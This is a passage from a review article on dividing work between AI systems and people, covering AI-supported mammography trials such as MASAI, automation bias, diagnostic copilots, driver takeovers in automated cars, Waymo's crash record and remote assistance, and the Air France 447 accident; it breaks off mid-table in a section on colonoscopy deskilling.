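Even with the same software, a screening programme's errors change depending on who sees each scan first, who sees whose answer, and whether anyone reads the scan at all. For example, a programme that rereads a sample of cleared scans will catch different mistakes from one that shows the software's marks to every radiologist.

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD compared several arrangements on the same 55,581 women. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and the AI scored it separately. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that any scan whose score passed a set threshold went to a consensus meeting of radiologists, even if neither reader had flagged it. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies by Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), gives the results.

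| Who reads before the meeting | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 2.93% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4.70 | 2.80% |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 4.84 | 3.10% |
| The AI alone | 4.43 | 1.55% |

Replacing one radiologist with the AI led to 11 more cancers being found and 73 fewer recalls. Adding the AI while keeping both radiologists led to the most cancers being found but also the most recalls, and it sent 38% more scans to the meeting.

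The table below covers the main ways to divide the reading.

| Workflow | Errors that become rarer | Errors that become more likely | Who could still catch them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read every scan | One reader's lapses | Needless recalls, if either reader's suspicion is enough | The consensus meeting |
| AI marks scans for each radiologist | Tumours that a reader would overlook | Needless recalls after false marks, and misses where the AI marks nothing | The other radiologist, who sees the same marks |
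| AI replaces the second radiologist | Tumours that people miss but the AI detects | Tumours that only the second radiologist would have seen | The remaining radiologist |
| AI sorts scans into single or double reading | Misses on high-risk scans | Misses on scans that the AI wrongly scores as low risk | One radiologist, who expects to find nothing |
| AI clears low-risk scans alone | False alarms on low-risk scans | Every cancer that the AI scores too low | Nobody, unless the programme rereads some scans |

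### Adding a reader or adding marks

Many European breast screening programmes use two radiologists because one alone misses many cancers. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of Danish records, the first reader alone caught 63.7% of the cancers that were found within two years. In southern Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's decision, which may lead her to repeat the first one's mistakes.

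Programmes have also tried giving radiologists software that marks suspicious areas. An older generation of this software increased false alarms and costs by too much to justify using it in screening. Newer software has done better. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each scan, and adding AI marks increased detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women without a significant change in recalls.

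A false mark from the AI may persuade the person reading the image. In the 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists the most, but the experiment included no readings without suggestions for comparison.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. Some of the AI's findings were false. The table shows how often readers rated the scans with false AI findings as unremarkable.

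| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

This supports the earlier finding that inexperienced readers are the easiest to mislead. It is weak evidence that experts can't be misled, because each percentage comes from only 30 readings and the experts in the mammography experiment did follow wrong advice.

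### Replacing the second reader

If the AI replaces the second radiologist and the first radiologist can't see its answer, its false marks can't influence her. But she and the AI will disagree more often, and someone has to settle the disagreements.

One German simulation left out the meeting and counted a recall whenever either the radiologist or the AI flagged a scan. It found the same 115 cancers as double reading, but recalls rose from 2,390 to 4,551. The higher figure is an upper limit, since a meeting would have dismissed some of the flags. In an Australian simulation that sent disagreements to another radiologist, roughly four times as many scans needed this extra opinion, and the programme found 694 cancers instead of 760.

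Simulations like the Australian one probably underestimate the AI. They replay old records, so when the AI flags a scan that the first radiologist passed, the simulation often settles the disagreement with the second radiologist's original decision. If both radiologists missed a tumour, the AI's detection isn't counted. ScreenTrustCAD avoided this problem because radiologists considered the AI's flags at real meetings, and its results were better.

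### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on sorting comes from MASAI, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in southern Sweden to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow.

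1. A commercial AI system, Transpara, gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, which were about 7% of the total.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they first read the scan without the AI's marks. They then turned the marks on, if the score was 8 or higher.
4. They had instructions to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk, except for obvious false alarms.
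5. They could refer difficult scans to a consensus meeting.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers detected, false alarms and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added results from two years of follow-up. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years.

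| Result | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = .031), and the false-alarm rates were practically the same. If 60 of 10,000 women had cancer, radiologists would find about 48 of the cancers with AI support and 44 without it, at these sensitivities. With AI support, they would do about 11,500 readings instead of 20,700.

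The radiologists did not simply follow the AI. In the first 80,000 women, the AI placed 490 scans in the top 1% of risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. Recalling the other 301 could have raised the number of false alarms in the AI group by up to half.

The gain may not have extended to every type of cancer. AI-supported screening found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, while double reading found 40. The difference could easily be due to chance, but a smaller Spanish study of AI support also found relatively fewer lobular cancers. A programme that finds more cancers overall should still check whether it finds fewer of some types.

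The trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and radiologists at a single unit read all the scans. Most of them had more than five years' experience, and the unit let only those with more than two years read scans alone. A programme with less experienced staff might not get the same results.

### What interval cancers reveal

Counting the cancers found at screening can make a programme look better than it is. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding them exposes her to treatment she doesn't need. An interval cancer was serious enough to be noticed without screening within a couple of years, so a fall in interval cancers is better evidence that screening is finding harmful cancers.

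In MASAI, the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .41). The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial met its aim of ruling out a rise of more than 20%. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than two centimetres (38 against 48), though Gommers and colleagues present these figures only as description.

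The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Chance may explain part of this difference. Most of the other 65 or so would probably have stayed hidden for at least two years under double reading. Finding them early may save lives or may be unnecessary, depending on how they would have grown.

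AI-supported screening found more cancers of both less and more aggressive types. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade. But it also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 found by double reading. It did not find more of the lowest-grade cancers that were still confined to the milk ducts.

This also affects the estimate of 48 cancers against 44. The AI group's sensitivity includes the slow-growing cancers as successes, while the control group's omits similar cancers that nobody found. If both groups really had about 355 cancers, the control group's total, the AI group's 82 interval cancers would imply a sensitivity of about 77%, or 46 cancers found out of 60. The benefit is probably real, but it may be smaller than the headline figures suggest.

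Better reading of mammograms can't prevent most interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 37 (31%). With so few preventable cases, an improvement is hard to measure even in a trial of 100,000 women.

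Britain's National Health Service is now recruiting for a larger trial, EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). A trial of that size could estimate the effect on interval cancers much more precisely if the follow-up is long enough.

### How sorting changes what readers expect

Radiologists find cancer in about six of every 1,000 women on an ordinary screening list. Sorting splits this list into lists with very different cancer rates, as Lång and colleagues' figures for the first 80,000 women in MASAI show.

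| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72 |
| Top 1% only (included in 10) | 490 | 136 | 278 |

A radiologist who knows which list she is reading should change her decision threshold, meaning how suspicious a scan has to look before she recalls the woman. Suppose she sees a faint shadow that is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women. The chance of cancer would be about 11% for a woman in an unsorted list, about 61% for a woman with a score of 10, and about 0.4% for a woman with a score of 1 to 7. Recalling the woman with a score of 10 but not the woman with the lower score could be the right decision even though their scans look alike.

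Lång and colleagues designed MASAI to take advantage of this. They expected that knowing the risk would lead radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. But if the AI overlooks a tumour and scores the scan too low, the low score can also make the radiologist less willing to trust what she sees on the scan.

Vigilance is a separate problem, because a radiologist may never notice the shadow. People tend to miss rare things more often than common ones, partly because they stop searching sooner. A radiologist who reads low-risk scans is there only to catch the cancers that the AI scores too low. If she read 5,000 of these scans a year, she would find about one cancer, so she would get almost no practice at recognising them.

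Lång and colleagues saw no harmful automation bias in MASAI, since the false-alarm rate did not rise. That suggests the AI's false marks did not mislead radiologists, but it shows little about whether they missed cancers on low-risk scans. The AI did not score the control group's scans, so the trial can't show how radiologists would have read similar low-risk scans without knowing the score. A programme could test its own readers by adding scans with known cancers to the low-risk list without telling them, much as Mitchell and colleagues proposed planting errors in the work of AI agents.

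### Scans that nobody reads

If radiologists find so little in low-risk scans, a programme might let the AI clear them. The Spanish AITIC trial tested this on 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. According to cancer.fr's summary, it ran two strategies in parallel on the same women. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, the AI cleared the low-risk scans and two radiologists read the rest with its support.

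*Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, from Radiology Business, reports on a strategy in which AI cleared some scans and radiologists read the rest with AI support. It cut radiologists' workload by more than 60% and raised detection by over 15%, while recalls rose by about 14%. Clearing a scan can't find a cancer, so the gain in detection must have come from the AI-supported reading. A programme that copied only the clearing would save time but shouldn't expect to find more cancers.

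*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* suggests how many cancers would be missed if AI automatically cleared low-scoring scans. Of 949 cancers that Norwegian radiologists found at screening, 26 (2.7%) had an AI score of 7 or lower. The share in MASAI was almost the same, at 6 of 244 (2.5%). Another 109 Norwegian women with such scores later had interval cancers, but two radiologists had already passed their scans, so automatic clearing would have made no difference.

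An AI given only the image also lacks information that the clinic has. Among the MASAI women with scores of 1 to 9, about a quarter of recalls followed symptoms they had reported, such as a lump. A programme that clears scans automatically would need to send women with symptoms to a doctor whatever their score.

### Deciding which cases need a person

A programme can use one rule to divide the cases. It should send a case to a person when

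*M* > *H* + *c*

Here *M* is the expected harm from the machine's error, *H* is the expected harm from the person's error, and *c* is the cost of the person's time. Expected harm is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. Cancers that the machine and the person would both miss add the same amount to *M* and *H*, so they don't affect the decision.

In MASAI, radiologists read 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers, or one for about every 5,100 readings. At 50 scans an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume, each cancer took about 100 hours to find. For scores of 8 or 9, each took about 210 readings, or four hours. Under the rule, leaving aside false alarms, a person should read the low-risk scans only if finding one more cancer is worth more than 100 hours of a radiologist's time.

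It may well be worth that much time, but a programme short of radiologists should also consider how else they could use the time. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, which works out at about 45 hours of reading for each extra cancer. At that rate, 100 hours of second readings elsewhere would find about two extra cancers instead of one.

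These averages treat every scan in a group alike. "Learning to defer" is a machine-learning method meant to apply the rule case by case. Developers train a system on past cases for which they have the scan, the person's decision and the true outcome. For each case, the system either answers or passes the case to the person. Training penalizes it for its own errors on the cases it keeps, and for the person's errors and for requiring a review on the cases it passes on. It therefore learns to keep the cases on which it is likely to do better than the person, and it can be weak on cases that people find easy because it can pass those on.

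The method depends on a good estimate of *H*, and people's error rates are hard to predict. The estimate may come from many radiologists' past decisions, while the case goes to one radiologist, who may be new or tired. The system also can't account for things that only the person can observe, as Nalisnick and colleagues showed. It may confidently keep an unfamiliar case, such as a scan from a new type of machine, and get it wrong. No person judges the cases the system clears, so developers gradually lose the data they need to correct it.

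Sorting also changes the behaviour that the system has learned to predict. The system learns how often radiologists err on an ordinary list, then gives them a list in which cancer is much more common or much rarer. Their vigilance and thresholds shift, so the old estimate of *H* no longer holds.

The same problem affects a simpler method that uses only the AI's confidence. In a German simulation of 82,851 scans, the AI dismissed the scans it was confident were normal, recalled women whose scans it was confident were abnormal, and left the rest to one radiologist. This method found 2,508 cancers, compared with 2,439 for a radiologist reading everything, and caused 8% fewer recalls. But the simulation reused decisions that radiologists had made on the full list. Only a trial with live reading could show whether they would do better on a shorter list with a higher proportion of cancers, or would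 recall too many women.

### Advice during a consultation

AI advice that arrives halfway through a consultation can change the evidence as well as the conclusion, because the evidence depends on what the doctor asks. In screening, the image is finished before anyone reads it.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested real-time diagnostic advice from an AI assistant with 13 family doctors in Spain. Each doctor held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model, drawn from a pool of 40 deliberately difficult cases. In randomly selected consultations, the assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. In the others, the doctors worked without it. They could not look anything up in either condition.

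Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, their list included the correct diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Their first choice was correct in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, but this difference could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

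The researchers also ran the assistant in the background during the unassisted consultations, which let them measure how often doctors made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its advice.

| When the AI's main suggestion was wrong | Consultations | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor could see the suggestion | 51 | 56.9% |
| Doctor could not see it | 47 | 40.4% |

The hidden run in the second row suggests that many of the matches in the first row would have happened anyway, so overreliance probably doesn't explain all of them. The adjusted difference between the two conditions was 17 points, but its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8, so the study doesn't establish whether seeing wrong suggestions misled the doctors.

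The high rate of shared mistakes may come partly from the order of work. The assistant had only the conversation to work from. If a doctor suspected a stomach problem and asked only about the stomach, the assistant would receive evidence only about the stomach and would tend to agree with her. Its agreement would then be weak confirmation, because her own questions had helped to produce it. The assistant's suggested questions could correct this by raising something she had not considered, or they could create the same problem in reverse by steering her towards the assistant's own wrong idea.

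The assistant seemed to help most with hard cases. With it, accuracy was 43.9 points higher in the hardest quarter of cases and 7.7 points lower in the easiest quarter. This pattern is probably exaggerated, because the researchers defined a hard case as one that unassisted doctors often got wrong, and cases averaged only about three unassisted consultations each. Some cases will have looked hard because those doctors were unlucky, and the assisted doctors would have done better on them even if the assistant were useless.

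The study also tested the product under favorable conditions. Doctors can normally look things up, and doing so might have narrowed the gap. At least one researcher was affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer. The study found no evidence that doctors with the assistant did better than the assistant alone.

Cusacovich and colleagues suggest separating generating ideas from endorsing a diagnosis. For example, the system could show its suggested questions during the consultation but hide its diagnoses until the doctor has entered her own. She would get help gathering evidence while there was still time to use it, and her first diagnosis would be less likely to copy the AI's. The study did not test this version, and the suggested questions could still reveal the AI's likely diagnoses.

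## What a person can do when the machine hands back control

A doctor who has doubts during a consultation can ask another question before she decides, but a driver who must take over from her car has only as much time as road conditions allow, and she may have been reading a message when the alert came.

The car's level of automation, on a scale created by the engineering body SAE International, determines what the driver has to be ready for. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, explains the levels in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

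| Type of automation | Who watches the road | What happens when the system can't cope |
|---|---|---|
| Partial automation (Level 2) | The driver, all the time | The driver must step in, even without a warning |
| Conditional automation (Level 3) | The car, in specified conditions | The car requests a takeover, and the driver must respond |
| High automation (Level 4) | The car, within its operating limits | The car brings itself to a safe stop |

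Level 2 systems such as Ford's BlueCruise are widely sold, and they depend on the kind of constant monitoring by the driver that failed in the Uber crash in Tempe. Level 3 cars are very rare, but they make the handover hardest because the driver may look away for an hour and must then take over competently within seconds.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a Level 3 car reaches roadworks where the lane markings have disappeared. Its driver has six things to do.

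1. Notice the request, which may be a sound, a light or a vibration.
2. Look up from the phone to the road and the mirrors.
3. Understand what is wrong and where the other vehicles are.
4. Decide whether to brake, steer or stay in the lane.
5. Act on the decision.
6. Stabilise the car, so that it holds its lane at a safe speed.

The steps of a takeover overlap, since a driver's hands can reach the wheel while her eyes are still searching the road. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), that input is generally defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. A takeover time of two seconds therefore means that the driver had begun to steer or brake by then, though she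 may not have known why she was doing so or had the car under control.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

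Many of the experiments compared two conditions directly, which is the best evidence of what speeds drivers up or slows them down.

| Comparison within an experiment | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time to respond instead of a short one | +1.35 seconds |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| A hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 seconds |
| A second takeover instead of a first | −1.00 second |
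| A takeover request instead of no request | −0.58 seconds |

A few studies found that drivers took back control about 1.4 seconds sooner when alerted by a sound or vibration than by a purely visual request. Age had no consistent effect.

The 2.72-second average is hard to interpret because takeover time varies with the time available, as the first row of the table shows. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers with 3 seconds to respond took 1.14 seconds on average, while those with 7 seconds took 3.04. People use some of the time they have, so takeover time reflects how urgent the situation seems as well as how fast the driver can move. An experiment that gives a long warning will therefore make drivers look slow.

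Some drivers also take much longer than the average. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 20 would take more than 7.8 seconds and about one in 80 more than 10. These drivers faced no immediate danger and might have been quicker in an emergency, but allowing only 4.33 seconds would still give many of them too little time.

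Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues compare them with manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers. Each manufacturer's average takeover time was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. The drivers in those records were probably testers watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone who has been watching a film would take over.

### Why a fast response can be a poor one

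A driver who swerves around a stopped lorry within a second, without checking her mirror, has a very short takeover time but may hit the car beside her.

Research that Liang and colleagues review suggests that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready changes little from one situation to another, probably because the movement is close to a reflex. Understanding the situation takes longer when the traffic is complicated. A loud alarm can speed up the movement without helping the driver understand the situation, and *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which some displays produced faster reactions but poorer actions. Drivers who get very little warning also respond quickly but tend to overreact.

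Researchers therefore also measure what the car does after the driver's first input. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) lists steering, braking, sideways acceleration, the gap to the obstacle and the time left before a collision. It also cites an earlier review, which concluded that drivers respond to takeovers much as they respond to emergencies when driving manually. In the most promising models, a driver gathers evidence of danger until she has enough to act. Under these models, a driver who has been looking away starts with almost no evidence, even if she can move her hands quickly.

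People's abilities also matter. In *Highly automated driving*, working memory was the main predictor of whether a driver avoided a collision, followed by hand–eye coordination and driving experience. Surprisingly, drivers who were better at holding back an impulse crashed more often, perhaps because they hesitated when the obstacle was already close. It would be unwise to select or train drivers based on one study.

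Liang and colleagues conclude from 100 articles that outcomes improve when the warning gives drivers more time than they need, but get worse when it is much too long. A driver who looks up and sees an empty road may take the request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer. The idea is sensible, but the review gives no figure for the buffer, and the prediction would have to be accurate for unusually slow drivers, who are the hardest to predict and the most likely to need it.

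### The distance covered during a warning

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must perform a fallback called a minimum risk manoeuvre, which it normally may not start until at least 10 seconds after the request. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 361 metres in those 10 seconds.

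| Event | Time after the request | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver in the experiments begins to steer or brake | 2.7 seconds | 98 metres |
| Latest point at which the car must intensify the warning | 4 seconds | 144 metres |
| Earliest normal start of the fallback manoeuvre | 10 seconds | 361 metres |
| Car at a standstill, if it then brakes at 4 m/s² | 19 seconds | 524 metres |

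The last row assumes the car keeps its full speed for the first 10 seconds. The car may slow down during that time, which would shorten the distance.

Ten seconds compares well with the experimental findings. Zhang and colleagues cite one review that judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered 10 seconds adequate. But the regulation doesn't guarantee every driver 10 seconds before a hazard, because the amount of warning depends on what has gone wrong.

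If an event is predictable, such as the car's motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, that means at least 524 metres before the exit, if the car neither slows down early nor brakes harder than 4 m/s².

For an unexpected event, such as a load falling from a truck, the car must issue the takeover request as soon as it detects the problem. If the load lies 150 metres ahead, the car will reach it in about 4 seconds. The regulation requires the system to keep driving during the warning, and to brake hard or steer around the obstacle if a collision is imminent.

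A severe failure, such as the loss of the power supply or an essential computer, is the worst case for the driver. The car may then start the fallback manoeuvre at once, because it might not be able to drive safely for another 10 seconds. It must still attempt a safe handover to the driver, but it might no longer meet the regulation's other requirements. The regulation requires manufacturers to declare such failures in advance, and it defines a severe failure of the lane-keeping system as very improbable.

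During the fallback manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². If it can change lanes, it should stop in the safest place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. The driver can take over at any point before the car stops. After that, it won't move again without her input, and she must restart the engine before she can use the system again.

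The manoeuvre limits the harm but does not remove it, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard. It also helps only if the driver does nothing. If she grabs the wheel after two seconds and steers, she will usually switch off both the system and this fallback, so a quick, confused response can leave her less protected than no response.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available to respond, using signs such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If the car hasn't confirmed at least two signs in the last 30 seconds, it must treat her as unavailable and warn her immediately. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must request a takeover. A driver who falls asleep could therefore travel for up to 45 seconds before the request and at least another 10 before the car begins its fallback manoeuvre. At full speed, the car would cover about 2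 kilometres in that time with a driver unable to take over. A camera can also confirm that a driver's eyes are open without showing that she could make sense of the road.

### Cars that never need a driver

A Level 4 car does not need to hand control back to a person within its operating limits. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, with common safety requirements and a shared method for validating the vehicles.

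The largest published crash record for such cars comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes how many fewer crashes its cars had than human drivers would have had over the same distance, as both numbers and percentages, which together give roughly these totals.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
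|---|---|---|---|
| Someone died or suffered a serious injury | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Someone reported any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Waymo's figures come from federally required crash reports and include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.

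Waymo raises its injury-crash figure for human drivers because people don't report about a third of these crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the figures for airbags and serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons harsher on its cars. However, it counts a serious-injury crash only once it has the police report, which can favor its cars. It has counted only three such crashes, so three more would lower the reduction from 95% to about 90%.

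Analysts have also questioned how widely the record applies, because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The comparison with human drivers includes no appreciable snow and doesn't adjust for the time of day. It covers all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, which makes it the right comparison for estimating what the cars change on today's streets. But it doesn't show whether the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver, and Waymo points out that nobody knows how many miles such people drive. The serious-injury figure also doesn't show the effect on deaths alone.

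IIHS made its own comparison, using reports from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

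This agreement makes the overall finding hard to dismiss, although IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage and had to use judgement to sort the crashes. The finding doesn't cover other companies' robotaxis, because those companies don't publish their driverless mileage. IIHS also concluded that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### What remote assistants can do

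Waymo's crash record reflects the performance of both its cars and the people who help them remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The assistants don't watch the cars continuously. When a car's software is uncertain, it sends an assistant a question and can use or reject the answer.

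Waymo's remote assistants don't steer or brake. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports one exception, a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents and could move a stopped vehicle. Tesla allows more remote control, and told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

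A remote assistant cannot respond fast enough to replace a driver in an emergency, so the car must handle anything urgent itself. Waymo gives a typical delay of 150 to 250 milliseconds in each direction, depending on whether the assistant is in the United States or abroad. A question and its answer therefore spend up to half a second in transit, during which a car at 35 miles per hour travels about 8 metres. The time the assistant takes to read the question adds to this delay. Assistants can help interpret the scene when the car has slowed or stopped.

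Remote assistants can also give a car the wrong answer. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a query to remote assistance to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

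In this incident, the car had stopped correctly, and a human assistant's advice led it to break the law. Companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and the office fairly cites the school bus incident as evidence against relying on that. A car that requests help because it can't interpret the scene is poorly equipped to detect bad advice. The incident is weaker support for the office's doubts about assistants without US driving licences. About half of Waymo's assistants work abroad with local licences, but this one was in Michigan. The problem also went beyond one bad answer. Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles in December for a software update after federal officials began investigating its cars for passing stopped school buses, and the Austin school district reported another case on 14 January.

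All seven companies that Markey's office asked refused to disclose how often assistants step in, but Waymo's staffing limits how much help its assistants can give. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo gives over 400,000 rides a week, so they have an average of less than two minutes available per ride. The cars therefore do most of the driving without help. But an average doesn't show what would happen if a flood or power cut stopped hundreds of cars at once and they all needed help from the same 70 people.

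Sometimes whoever is nearby has to take control. During a shooting in Austin in 2026, a police officer had to get into a Waymo car and move it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that he took about 30 seconds to get in, then nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automation and drive to a nearby garage. Police and fire crews may therefore need to know how to take over driverless cars.

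### Air France 447

An airliner at cruising height can't stop while its pilots wait for advice. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its 2012 final report.

Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft's computers received inconsistent speed readings and disconnected the autopilot, and then the automatic control of engine thrust. They also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, the loss of lift that occurs when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle. One co-pilot announced within about a second that he had the controls.

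The pilot's takeover time was excellent, but he pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to almost 38,000 feet, losing speed until it stalled. The speed readings returned to normal within about a minute, but by then the pilots had to recognise the stall and recover from it, as well as understand the readings.

The pilots were getting confusing information. The stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, but neither pilot mentioned it. Later, the measured airspeed fell so low that the computers treated their readings as invalid, and the warning stopped even though the aircraft was still stalled. When the nose came down and the readings became valid again, the warning returned. An already confused pilot could have concluded that lowering the nose was making matters worse, when it was necessary to end the stall. The display that guides steering also disappeared and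 reappeared, and its indications may at times have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. He had to work out the situation from instruments that seemed to contradict each other and from two colleagues who didn't understand it. None of the three identified the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the handover, and everyone on board died.

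Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so the sudden handover didn't make the crash inevitable. Holding the aircraft's attitude and engine power roughly steady would have given the pilots time to think. The accident is a strong example of the gap between acting and understanding. It is weaker evidence that automation had eroded the pilots' skill, because the BEA found that the co-pilots had received no training at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

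### Does unused skill fade?

Better evidence of skill loss would compare the same people's unaided work before and after they began to use automation. A widely reported study from Poland did this for colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covered four centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible polyps on the screen. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

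The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. They compared the three months before the AI was introduced with the three months after. In the later period, the examination date determined whether the doctor used the AI.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
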